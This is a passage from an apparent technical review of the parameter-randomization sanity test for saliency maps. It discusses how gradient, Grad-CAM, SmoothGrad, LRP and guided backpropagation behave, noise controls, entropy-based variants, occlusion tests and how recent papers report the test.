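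Their explanation is that embeddings have no strong visual structure and that positive and negative scores cancel in the sum. Cancellation can't be the whole reason, because summing a pixel's three color channels would still give bright pixels larger scores than dark ones on average. It also matters that, as they note, the multiplier varies little in the text model. If all token embeddings are about equally far from the baseline, no token stands out, just as an evenly bright image leaves no outline.

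The comparison between text and images is less clear than their conclusion suggests. They used cosine similarity for text and SSIM for images, and these measures treat signs differently. The signed Spearman correlation for the image maps also fell to about zero, with or without the multiplier. The correlations for text varied more between draws, and symmetric random weights in the classification layer would produce a median near zero anyway. Their results show that the multiplier leaves less of a pattern in text, but not that the map of a particular sentence always changes more.

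### A method built to pass

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, kept the multiplier and removed pixels from the map instead. They computed gradient times input for every class and found that many pixels had a positive score for several classes at once. On an image of a handwritten 3, the maps for 3, 5 and 7 all showed the digit clearly. They argued that such pixels do little to explain why the network predicted one class rather than another.

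Their method, competitive gradient times input, compares each pixel's scores across all classes. The map for the chosen class keeps a positive score only if no other class has a higher score for that pixel, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. The method sets all other scores to zero. For example, if a pixel's scores are 0.5 for "junco", 0.7 for "robin" and −0.2 for "banjo", the pixel is zero in the junco map, even though it counts in favor of a junco.

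The comparison between classes makes sense only if their scores are on the same scale. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input scales the logit by the same factor, so the scores of gradient times input add up to the logit. For VGG-19, which has biases, Gupta and Arora found that the sum was still roughly proportional to the logit.

They argue that competition makes the map of a random network nearly blank, because each of the $k$ classes is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel, so a pixel becomes zero with probability $1 - 1/k$. Under their own rule, the probability is slightly lower, since the chosen class can also keep a pixel by having the lowest negative score. If the scores are independent and symmetric about zero, the chosen class keeps about $2/k$ of the pixels. That is 0.2 percent for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, but 20 percent for the ten classes of MNIST,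 where a faint digit might remain.

In the trained network, the chosen class has a much higher logit than the others, often two or four times as high, so its scores must add up to more. Gupta and Arora use this difference in a simplified model, with simulations, to argue that competition between classes leaves a substantial part of the map intact. They add that high scores are concentrated on few pixels. If each class has its high scores on a fifth of the pixels, independently of the other classes, two classes compete seriously for only 4 percent of all pixels.

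On VGG-19, the competitive map of a bird became almost blank as soon as they randomized the top layer. It also became almost blank when they randomized any single layer, which their argument does not fully explain, because the classes are not interchangeable if the top layer keeps its learned weights. Ordinary gradient times input showed the bird in every case. They also applied the competition to LRP on VGG-16. After they randomized several blocks, the ordinary maps showed the bird and the competitive maps showed much less of it.

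All these results are judgments by eye on a few images. Similarity scores would be hard to interpret here, because SSIM scores two nearly blank regions as similar and a map of mostly zeros has mostly tied ranks. The pass is also less informative because the competition is designed to blank the map whenever the classes are interchangeable. The blank maps confirm that the rule works as intended, but they are not evidence that it keeps the right pixels in a trained network. Gupta and Arora judged the trained network's maps comparable in quality to those of gradient times input, also by eye.

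### Signed scores and unsigned pictures

Someone who uses the signed scores can treat integrated gradients and gradient times input as passing the test. For example, they might add up the scores in a region to see whether it counted for or against a class. Randomizing the network's parameters changes the signs of the scores, so these sums change too.

Both methods fail for someone who looks at a one-color picture, because the outline of the bird can't support a claim about what the network learned. They also fail for any procedure that discards the signs, such as masking the pixels with the largest absolute scores, since these pixels will tend to be far from the baseline in any network. Failing in this way doesn't show how well a method does at other tasks. LRP changes little under randomization, but Binder et al. (2022) point out that it clearly outperforms several gradient-based methods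 in tests that cover up parts of the image.

Showing sign with two colors only partly helps. When Gupta and Arora drew gradient times input in red and blue, the bird's structure was still visible whichever layer they randomized. The colors within the outline change, but a viewer has to compare them with the trained network's map to notice, which is possible when the two maps are shown side by side.

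## Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM: the reported passes

Adebayo and colleagues reported that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the test. They also ran it on SmoothGrad and VarGrad, but did not say whether either passes. Nobody has overturned the two reported passes, and the formulas of both methods show that their maps depend on the weights in the top layers. The gradient's low similarity scores are harder to interpret, because noisy maps can also produce low scores.

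### The gradient in the two papers of 2018

*Sanity Checks* describes the gradient map as sensitive to the weights under cascading randomization. For independent randomization, it reports only that the results correspond to those of the cascade. The average signed rank correlation on Inception v3 was near zero once the top layers were random. As with integrated gradients, this average is informative only if the correlations for single draws are also near zero.

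In the workshop paper a few months earlier, Adebayo and colleagues had described the same method's results on the same network quite differently. They reported the same plateau over the middle blocks as for integrated gradients and called it "a remarkable consistency". They added that the gradient changed more than any other method as the cascade approached the lower layers.

Neither paper explains the change of description, but the measures go a long way towards explaining it. The workshop paper used only the absolute rank correlation, and *Sanity Checks* added the signed one. A gradient map can lose its signs and keep some of its pattern of large and small scores. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the trained lower layers' outputs with respect to the pixels, and let $u$ be the signal that arrives from the layers above. The gradient map is

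$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = J^T u$$

Randomizing the upper layers replaces $u$ but leaves $J$ unchanged. If the entries of the new $u$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $c^2$, the score of pixel $i$ has mean zero and variance $c^2 \sum_j J_{ji}^2$. The signs of the scores are then random, but the trained lower layers still determine which pixels tend to get large scores.

The earlier formula for maps that share a multiplier shows how large this effect can be, if we replace a pixel's brightness with the typical size of its score. Suppose a fifth of the pixels have scores of typical size 1 and the rest have scores of typical size 0.2. The absolute values of two otherwise unrelated maps then have a Pearson correlation of about 0.44, although the signed correlation is zero. The absolute curve can therefore plateau while the signed correlation is near zero. The plateau should end when the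 cascade reaches the lower layers, where the workshop paper found the largest change.

### Grad-CAM's pass and its high SSIM

*Sanity Checks* states in its text that Grad-CAM passes, although Grad-CAM's SSIM curve on Inception v3 is high. The curve is high largely because the SSIM window is small. Inception v3's last feature maps have 8 by 8 cells, so each cell covers about 37 pixels of a 299-pixel image, and the map is nearly flat within a window 5 pixels wide. If the map rises from 0 to 0.5 across one cell, its standard deviation inside the window is about 0.02. At that level, as calculated earlier, even two unrelated patterns get a covariance factor of 0.82. The SSIM of two Grad-CAM maps therefore depends mainly on their average brightness in each window, and it is close to 1 wherever both are blank.

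The formula gives better evidence that Grad-CAM depends on the top layer. Inception v3 averages each of its last feature maps over all positions and has a single layer of weights above them, so Grad-CAM's weight for a feature map is proportional to the top weight that connects it to the class. Suppose two feature maps have four cells each, $(4, 2, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 3, 1)$. With the learned weights $1$ and $-0.5$, the weighted sum is $(4, 1.5, -1.5, -0.5)$ and the map is $(4, 1.5, 0, 0)$. With the random weights $-0.3$ and $0.8$, the map is $(0, 0.2, 2.4, 0.8)$, so the highlight moves from the first cell to the third.

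The pass covers fewer networks than the gradient's. Grad-CAM needs a convolutional layer, so it does not exist for the MLP.

### SmoothGrad and VarGrad

The summary of *Sanity Checks*, read literally, includes SmoothGrad among the methods whose maps can look alike even though the ranking has changed. But the text describes this only for integrated gradients and gradient times input. It describes SmoothGrad's behavior only for the test with shuffled labels, where the SmoothGrad and gradient maps both changed substantially.

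The curves support a pass for SmoothGrad of the same kind as the gradient's. SmoothGrad is not among the three methods that the paper lists at the top of the SSIM plot. Its map is an average of gradients, each linear in the top weights, so randomizing those weights changes the map too.

VarGrad appears in the appendix, in plots for the MNIST networks under both kinds of randomization. Adebayo and colleagues don't discuss these curves, but they cite Seo and co-authors, who showed that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and captures higher-order derivatives. In a ReLU network, the gradient varies only where the added noise switches units on or off. At the input $(1, 1)$, the toy network's third hidden unit is exactly at its threshold, so small noise switches it on in half of the copies. The gradient is $(3, -3)$ in those copies and $(1, -1)$ in the others, so the VarGrad map is $(1, 1)$.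 With the random top weights $(-1, 2, 1)$, the two gradients are $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, and the map is $(0.25, 0.25)$, which differs from the original only in scale.

When many units are near their thresholds, each adds a pattern to the VarGrad map in proportion to the square of its top-layer weight, apart from interactions between units that switch together. Squares are never negative, so the differences between them can average out over many units, much as they do for the positive parts of the top-layer weights in guided backpropagation. VarGrad could therefore be insensitive to the top layer for a similar reason. This would show at the first step of the cascade, so anyone using VarGrad has reason to look closely at that step.

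### Why noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues wanted to know why the gradient does better than guided backpropagation and LRP under randomization but worse in tests that cover up parts of the image. Part of their answer is a theorem about SSIM. Consider two maps, one from the trained and one from the randomized network, and fix their means in a window. Among all pairs whose expected covariance is not negative, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, and that minimum is at most

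$$\frac{C_2}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) + C_2}$$

The covariance appears only in the numerator of the second SSIM factor, so for given variances that factor is smallest at zero covariance, where it equals the expression above. The first factor, which contains the means, is at most 1 in absolute value because $2|m_A m_B| \le m_A^2 + m_B^2$. For maps scaled to the range −1 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the window, the bound is about 0.02.

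Two maps of independent noise have zero covariance, so a method that returns random numbers gets about the best (lowest) score possible. Even without the condition on the covariance, such a method gets a very low score. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for the rank correlation, which falls to 0 when the ranks have zero covariance, and for the mean squared difference of normalized maps, which rises to about 2 when the maps have zero covariance. In their top-down runs on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, the gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2. They thought this might indicate noise, although a method that reacted strongly to the weights would get the same value.

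The theorem matters for the gradient because, in deep ReLU networks, gradients statistically resemble noise. The gradient is constant within a region of inputs where no unit switches on or off, and it jumps at the region's border. Moving the toy network's input from $(1.1, 1)$ to $(1, 1.1)$ switches off one unit and changes the gradient from $(3, -3)$ to $(1, -1)$. In a deep network, a tiny change to an image can switch many units at once, so two images that look the same can have quite different gradient maps. According to Binder and colleagues, gradient times input has the same problem, and integrated gradients and SmoothGrad have it to a lesser degree.

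A simple model shows how noise and sensitivity get mixed up. Suppose that each map is the sum of a stable part with variance $s$ and independent noise with variance $n$, and that the stable parts before and after randomization have correlation $c$. The correlation one measures is

$$\rho = c \cdot \frac{s}{s + n}$$

A similarity score of 0.2 could come from a noiseless method whose map changed a lot ($c = 0.2$, $n = 0$) or from a noisy method whose stable part hardly changed ($c = 0.8$, $n = 3s$), and we can't tell which from the score alone.

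### Averaging the noise away

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) proposed two modified tests in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, a workshop paper, and tested them at greater length in 2024. The first, Smooth MPRT (MPRT stands for model parameter randomization test), averages each network's maps over $N$ noisy copies of the image before comparing them:

$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + g_i),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat E(x + g_i)\right)$$

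Here $\hat E$ is the map of the randomized network and $\rho$ is any similarity measure. In the simple model, if averaging 50 copies divides the noise variance by 50, the noisy method's correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.75, while the noiseless method's stays at 0.2.

Hedström and colleagues ran this test with SSIM on 1,000 ImageNet images, randomizing from the bottom up. They tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies, and recommend 50 because the results changed little beyond that. SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods, including SmoothGrad, and hardly at all for guided backpropagation and one variant of LRP. One would expect this if noise had been lowering the gradient's similarity scores.

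After averaging, the widest gap between any two methods shrank by only about a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The widest gap may not involve the gradient, or the same two methods before and after averaging, so this decrease doesn't measure how much noise contributes to the gradient's low scores. The bottom-up order also makes the differences between methods smaller to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show how much averaging would change the top-down results of 2018.

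For the plain gradient, Smooth MPRT is the ordinary test applied to SmoothGrad. The higher SSIM therefore also means that SmoothGrad's maps stay more similar to the originals after randomization than the gradient's do. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that their test blurs the distinction between such methods. They also note that noise is arguably a property of a method, so a score computed without it may not describe the maps people will see.

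### Measuring a rise in entropy

The second test, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much the entropy $\xi$ of the map rises when the whole network is randomized:

$$q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi(\hat E) - \xi(E)}{\xi(E)}, \qquad \xi(E) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

To compute $\xi$, one sorts a map's scores into $B$ bins by value, and $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. Hedström and colleagues used 100 bins. With four bins, a map with 70 percent of its pixels in one bin and 10 percent in each other bin has an entropy of 0.94. If the random network's map fills the bins evenly, its entropy is 1.39, and the score is 0.47. The idea is that a random network's output is closer to uniform, so a faithful map of it should contain less information.

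A later study tested ten methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet, and on a small convolutional network with MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was best in every setting, and none reached the entropy of pure noise even after full randomization. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result.

They also included a control that returned random numbers as its map. Such a map fills the 100 bins about evenly for any network, so its entropy is near the maximum of 4.6 before and after randomization, and its score should be about 0. The control ranked lower than in the original test, which Hedström and colleagues count as an advantage. In some settings, however, epsilon-LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked below it by small margins, which suggests that the entropy of their maps barely rose or even fell.

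These low ranks are weak evidence against Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, because the entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are. If Grad-CAM's highlight moves from one side of the image to the other and keeps its shape, the entropy stays the same and the test result is 0. Conversely, taking the cube root of every pixel's score keeps the pixels in the same order but can raise the entropy a great deal. Guided backpropagation ranks high for a similar reason. Its map has large blank areas for a trained network but not for a random one, so randomization spreads the scores over more bins and raises the entropy, even though the map doesn't depend on the top layers.

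Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by checking whether each one gave stable scores and rankings under slight disturbances and different ones under drastic disturbances. On a scale where a perfect test would score 1, the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 over 16 combinations of network, data set and group of methods. Each of the two new tests scored higher than the original in 12 of the 16, in many cases by less than one standard deviation. A test can be reliable in this sense and still measure something other than dependence on the learned weights.

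### How much of each pass remains

The gradient's pass is valid as a yes-or-no result. At the first step of the cascade, the image and all the lower layers are the same for both maps, so the same units are active below the top layer, and any difference between the maps must come from the new top weights, however noisy the maps look. But the noise makes the size of the change unreliable as evidence of quality, so the 2018 curves don't show that the gradient explains a network better than a method with higher similarity scores.

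SmoothGrad also passes in the yes-or-no sense, though its maps change less by SSIM and there is no explicit verdict on it in the 2018 paper. The objection about noise applies least to Grad-CAM, because in a network like Inception v3 the gradient it uses is simply the set of top weights, which stays the same when the image changes slightly. Grad-CAM's weak point is measurement, since SSIM with a small window barely registers the movement of a broad highlight. Rank correlation or the overlap of the highlighted regions would suit it better. VarGrad can't be counted as passing until someone reports how it behaves at the top of the cascade on a large network.

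### A control for noise

A useful control is to add noise to the input, so faint that the logits hardly change, then recompute the map on the unrandomized network and measure its correlation $r$ with the original map. If $r$ is 0.9 and the correlation after randomization is 0.2, noise can't explain the drop. If $r$ is only 0.25, most of the drop would have occurred without changing the weights.

Repeating this with the randomized network gives a second value, $\hat r$, and in the simple model one can then correct for the noise in both maps:

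$$c = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{r\,\hat r}}$$

With $\rho = 0.2$ and both controls at 0.9, $c$ is 0.22. With the same $\rho$ but $r = 0.25$ and $\hat r = 0.36$, $c$ is 0.67, so the stable part of the map has changed much less than the raw correlation suggests. For this calculation, $\rho$ should compare the trained network's map of the original image with the randomized network's map of the perturbed image. Otherwise the maps can share noise from lower layers that the two networks have in common. The correction applies to the Pearson correlation and only roughly to the rank correlation. SSIM has no equivalent correction, but one can still report the uncorrected control beside the test result.

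If the perturbation is too small, few units switch and $r$ is close to 1 for any method, but a perturbation that is too large may really change what the network bases its output on. Reporting $r$ at several sizes, together with the change in the logit, helps a reader judge whether the size is suitable. The control also doesn't detect noise that is independent of the image, such as random numbers seeded with the weights, which are identical for every input to the same network.

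## What a pass or a failure allows one to conclude

A failure can be enough to reject a method for a particular task. But the test alone does not establish any of the three conclusions people tend to draw from its results: that a failing method ignores the model, that a passing method is faithful to it, or that the method whose maps change most is the best.

### Why a faithful map may keep some structure

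Similar maps before and after randomization are evidence that a method ignores the model's weights only if a faithful method would have produced different maps. The claim that failing methods ignore the model goes back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, where Adebayo and colleagues wrote that some widely used methods are independent of the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues repeated it in 2024 about guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM.

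In a top-down cascade, even a faithful map stays partly the same, because pixels to which the untouched lower layers don't respond should score near zero both before and after randomization. Suppose 60 percent of the pixels are like this, and the scores of the other 40 percent become unrelated to their original values. By the earlier formula for shared zeros, the absolute rank correlation is still 0.92, even though every score that could change has changed. The signed correlation would be about zero if positive and negative scores were equally common.

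The argument holds only approximately, because trained layers usually respond weakly to a patch of grass rather than not at all. Binder and colleagues checked it on the VGG-16 network in which they had randomized the layers above the twelfth. They used LRP to explain the summed activations of the twelfth layer, and found that the lake, the grass and other uniform surfaces already had low scores there.

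One proposal is to measure the change only over pixels that matter to the untouched layers, found by computing a map of those layers' activations. In the example with 60 percent irrelevant pixels, this would lower the absolute correlation from 0.92 to about 0. But the choice of pixels then depends on a saliency method, and an error in that method would distort the test.

### Strongly active features tend to stay dominant

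Above the untouched layers, a randomized unit adds up its inputs after multiplying each by a random weight. Large inputs usually dominate this sum, and Binder and colleagues' second theorem shows by how much. Take a strong and a weak group of positive activations, with every strong activation at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. If the weights $w_i$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the groups contribute

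$$Z_{\text{strong}} = \sum_{i \in \text{strong}} w_i x_i, \qquad Z_{\text{weak}} = \sum_{i \in \text{weak}} w_i x_i$$

Both totals have a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance proportional to the group's sum of squared activations. The ratio $Z_{\text{weak}}/Z_{\text{strong}}$ therefore has a Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric about zero and has heavy tails. Its scale is

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{weak}} x_i^2}{\sum_{\text{strong}} x_i^2}} \le \frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{weak}}}{n_{\text{strong}}}}$$

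where $n$ is the number of activations in a group. If the strong group's total is positive, the weak group outweighs it when the ratio is at least 1. The probability of this is the tail of the Cauchy distribution beyond 1:

$$P(Z_{\text{weak}} \ge Z_{\text{strong}} \mid Z_{\text{strong}} > 0) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{\gamma} \le \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{strong}}}{n_{\text{weak}}}}\right)$$

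For groups of equal size and $K = 3$, the arctangent is 1.249, and the bound is $0.5 - 1.249/3.142 = 0.10$. For $K = 10$, the arctangent is 1.471 and the bound is 0.03. These values assume that the strong group contributes positively. If one compares the absolute values of the two totals instead, the bounds double to 0.20 and 0.06.

The sizes of the groups matter too. If weak activations are nine times as common as strong ones, they outweigh the strong group more often in total. However, the brightness of a region in a map depends on the average score per pixel, and Binder and colleagues show that for averages the effect of group size is reversed:

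| | $K = 3$ | $K = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Weak group nine times as large, totals | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Weak group nine times as large, averages | 0.04 | 0.01 |

They measured activations in trained ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 networks, averaging over 1,000 ImageNet images, to see what values occur in practice. They compared the top 5, 10 and 15 percent of the activations in a layer with the bottom 10 to 50 percent. The probabilities were low, and in some layers of ResNet-50 they were almost zero because the weaker half of the activations was close to zero. The comparison leaves out the activations in between, which are closer in size to the strongest ones and could overtake them more easily.

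An input that contributes a lot to a unit does not necessarily get a high score in the map. Binder and colleagues prove that if two inputs feed only into the same unit, and that unit has positive relevance, the input with the larger positive contribution gets a score at least as large in absolute value as the other's. The proof covers gradient times input, one variant of LRP, and Shapley values, which divide an output among the inputs by a rule from game theory. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, which depends on an input's weight but not directly on how active the input is. The gradient may therefore change more than LRP under randomization partly because it measures something else.

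The theorem covers a single unit, and for whole networks Binder and colleagues rely on maps that are consistent with it. The theorem also explains only why the same regions stand out. Among features of about equal strength, the random weights determine which contributes most, so a faithful map has to change for those features.

Both arguments predict some similarity between maps, but not a map that hardly changes at all. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the features of both animals may be strongly active, but the "cat" and "dog" logits use them differently. Guided backpropagation still gives nearly the same map for both logits.

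### How the task affects the result

A map can also stay the same because of what is in the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, use MNIST as their simplest example. The digit is the only structure in an MNIST image, so a correct map of the trained network highlights it, and a map of a random network can reasonably highlight it too. The two maps then look alike even if the saliency method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where many photographs show one centered object.

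They call the task a confounder. In their causal graph, the task determines both the trained network and the images used for testing, and the network and the image together determine the map. To measure the effect of training on the map of an image $x$, they average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network of the same architecture. The 2018 test used only the standard task for each data set.

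"Confounder" is too strong a word, because the test uses the same image for both networks, which already blocks the path in the graph from the network through the task and the image to the map. But the equation is still valid as a point about generalization, since maps that are the same for one task may differ for another.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks where they knew which part of the image a correct map should highlight. In the simplest task, they deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with probability 1/2 and trained a network to detect the deletion. On complete digits, the guided backpropagation map of this network clearly differed from that of a random network.

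In another experiment, a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing was added to each MNIST image. One network was trained to identify which shape, if any, had been added, and another to identify the digit. Each reached a test accuracy of 0.99. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and all of these maps differed from those of a random network.

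They also combined pairs of small ImageNet pictures, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The picture from the first group appeared in a random position, and its class was always the label. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on these pairs until it reached a test accuracy of about 0.77. For a pair showing an espresso and a baboon, both saliency methods then highlighted only the espresso. With a ResNet-18 that had random weights, or with the pretrained one before fine-tuning, they highlighted both pictures.

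Yona and Greenfeld conclude that both methods pass their modified test, so it gives no reason to prefer the gradient. They accept that a method independent of the model is useless for debugging, but they think the test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye. Like the corrected results described earlier, it shows that guided backpropagation depends on the model. It doesn't overturn the method's failure at the top of the network, because Yona and Greenfeld did not randomize the top layers separately. Networks trained on different tasks can also differ in their lower layers, so a method that ignores the top layer can still produce different maps for them. Yona and Greenfeld also relied on the 2018 paper for the claim that guided backpropagation hardly changes on ordinary MNIST, and the bug may have contributed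 to that result.

According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), a failure shows that, for a particular combination of method and task, the network's built-in bias is strong enough to produce something that looks like an explanation. It does not show that the method is generally insensitive to weights. A failure is more informative when the test images contain several objects and only one determines the label, because a correct map of the trained network then has to leave out the other objects.

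### Why a pass does not make a method faithful

Some evaluation guides treat the test as a measure of faithfulness, also called fidelity. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines a high-fidelity explanation as one that accurately reflects the factors that were important to the model, and presents the randomization test as a way to assess fidelity. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, also lists the test under fidelity.

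According to *Evaluating Explainability*, a change in the explanation indicates that it depends on the model's internal mechanisms. Such dependence is a weaker property than fidelity. The method described earlier that swaps the two entries of the gradient depends on the weights as much as the gradient does, but it ranks the wrong input first.

An occlusion test can expose this error. It covers the parts of the input that the map ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. For the linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2$ at the input $(4, 1)$, the output is 12.5. Setting $x_1$, which the gradient ranks first, to zero lowers the output to 0.5, while setting $x_2$, which the swapped map ranks first, to zero lowers it only to 12.

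Other recent work also distinguishes the two properties. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the predictions of a weather model, uses "sensitivity" for what randomization measures and "faithfulness" for what deletion tests measure. The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes the result of a randomization test and, separately, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.

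### The conflict with occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation beat the gradient in occlusion tests, even though the gradient changes more under randomization. A larger change therefore does not necessarily mean a better method. They used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and the same three architectures as for their activation measurements. In each image, they replaced the 30 patches with the highest average scores, one after another, with the corresponding patches from a blurred copy, and recorded the softmax score after each replacement. They ran the test with patches 8 and 15 pixels wide.

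A faster fall in the score means the patches highlighted by the map mattered more to the network. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The latter three had done better in the top-down cascade on the same networks.

Noise explains part of this conflict, because it lowers the similarity between maps and makes a map worse at finding important patches. Another part arises because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the input, while an occlusion test makes a large one. In the earlier example of saturation, the gradient at $x = 2$ is correctly zero, since a tiny change there does not affect the output, but replacing the input with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

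Guided backpropagation can do well in an occlusion test even though it ignores the top layer. Many ImageNet photographs show a single object, and the features the lower layers detect are often on that object. Covering those features lowers the score for the correct class, even if the map would be the same for any other class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation would select nearly the same patches for both classes, so it would be unlikely to do well for both.

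The use of blurred patches may also favor guided backpropagation. Blurring hardly changes a uniform area, so a map that marks edges has an advantage over a noisy map that sometimes selects blank sky. The comparison didn't include an edge detector, which would be a useful control. If an edge detector did as well as guided backpropagation, the comparison would provide little evidence about how the maps depend on the network.

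Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion produces partly implausible images and that different ways of changing a region give different results. They used blurred patches because these keep the image's colors and stand out less than random ones. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that the result can depend on the size of the covered regions, on what replaces them, and on whether one measures the network's confidence in the predicted or the true class. With a softmax, the score for a class can also fall merely because another class's logit rises.

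An alternative is to remove the highest-scoring features from the data and retrain the network, so that it is tested on the same kind of images it was trained on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites a benchmark of this kind by Hooker and co-authors, in which several saliency methods did about as well as random rankings. But retraining produces a different network, so the benchmark doesn't directly test an explanation of the original one.

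Occlusion tests alter the image given to the trained network, whereas the randomization test alters the network itself and uses the same image. A method can therefore find important regions without depending on the top layer, or find them poorly despite depending on every layer, and neither result invalidates the other.

### Rejecting a method and ranking methods

Adebayo and colleagues proposed the test as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks. Every method's maps stay the same under some changes to the model or data. If a task requires the map to reflect such a change, the method is unsuitable. Guided backpropagation is insensitive to the top layer, so it is unsuitable for finding an error in that layer or for explaining why a network chose "cat" over "dog". It may still be suitable for showing which patterns the lower layers detect.

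Adebayo et al. wrote that they hoped their paper, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", would lead to more rigorous evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods". But it lists methods that pass and fail, and concludes that those that fail cannot support tasks that need explanations faithful to the model. Readers therefore had some grounds for taking the list as a general verdict.

Binder and colleagues don't dispute that changing the parameters should change the model's behavior and therefore the explanation. They accept the similarity score as a yes-or-no test but not as a way to rank saliency methods. In their 2022 preprint, they wrote that the test is often overestimated. They used milder wording in the 2023 conference version, and in its conclusion they warn against relying on any single evaluation method and recommend combining several.

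Critics of the test object that randomization turns a trained model into an implausible one, so it is unclear what the test measures about a model in use. This is a good reason not to treat the similarity score as a measure of a method's quality. The objection matters less when the test is used to reject a method, because the randomized network then serves only as a control and its predictions are irrelevant.

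Ranking methods by their similarity scores can be harmful even when all of them pass. The conference version warns that tuning a method to do well under top-down randomization may select noisier explanations. For example, someone who chose the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad to minimize the correlation could end up using a single copy, which would keep all the noise.

A yes-or-no test needs a threshold, because if any change at any step counts as a pass, even guided backpropagation passes. A stricter threshold can reject a faithful method whose map keeps the same irrelevant pixels and strong features after randomization, while a noisier method passes. It is safest to reject a method when the maps before and after randomization have a similarity close to 1, the logits have clearly changed, and the task depends on the randomized layers. Guided backpropagation meets these conditions when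 the top layer is randomized, for any task that requires telling classes apart.

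## Running the test on a new method and reporting the result

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 show how researchers now run the test on new methods and models. Most describe it in a paragraph or two and leave out much of what a reader needs to judge the result.

In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie tested the maps of HiT, a classifier they derived from the vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and gathers the evidence in an extra vector, the class token. HiT computes each logit as a sum of contributions from the patches, and its map shows these contributions.

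In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho split a ReLU network into two networks with non-negative weights, so that the difference between their outputs equals the original network's output. They adapted existing saliency methods to the split network and called the new methods SplitLRP, SplitCAM and SplitGrad.

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) asked whether larger networks give better maps, and used the test to check five saliency methods. In *GeoXplain*, Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026) presented software that shows which parts of the atmosphere influenced a forecast by the weather model Aurora.

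| Paper | Randomized | Measured | Missing from the description of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Disentangling Visual Transformers* | Layers in cascade, starting with the classification layer | Absolute rank and Pearson correlations | Initialization, seeds, number of images, change in output, noise control |
| *Hidden Monotonicity* | Top three layers of VGG-16 together, with Gaussian weights | HOG similarity, signed Spearman correlation, SSIM | Scale of the weights, seeds, change in output, noise control |
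| Cedro and Chlebus | Ten randomly chosen layers | One minus the absolute correlation | Type of correlation, initialization, change in output, noise control |
| Koprolin and colleagues | Groups of layers in cascade, and the whole model | Energy of the maps, number of collapsed maps, Pearson correlation for the gradient | Initialization, values during the cascade, change in output |

### What follows from the choice of layers

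Randomizing the top three layers of VGG-16 shows whether a map depends on how the network turns its features into a class. SplitLRP's maps hardly changed, so they do not depend on it. Zimmermann and Loho attribute this to the very large gradients that build up when all weights are non-negative. Sixt and colleagues' theorem explains it more directly, since repeated multiplication by non-negative matrices pulls all signals sent back through the network toward one direction. Maps taken at layer 26, just below the random layers, changed slightly more than maps taken at layer 7. This fits the theorem, because the signal had passed through fewer matrices by layer 26.

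The 13 convolutional layers kept their learned weights, so the result does not show that SplitLRP ignores the whole network.

Cedro and Chlebus randomized ten layers drawn from each network, rather than using a cascade or independent randomization. Ten layers are more than half of ResNet-18 but only a tenth of ResNet-101. If every layer was equally likely to be drawn, the top layer had a 56 percent chance of being randomized in ResNet-18 and a 10 percent chance in ResNet-101, so the test was quite different for the two networks. In both, skip connections could have carried much of the original signal past the randomized layers.

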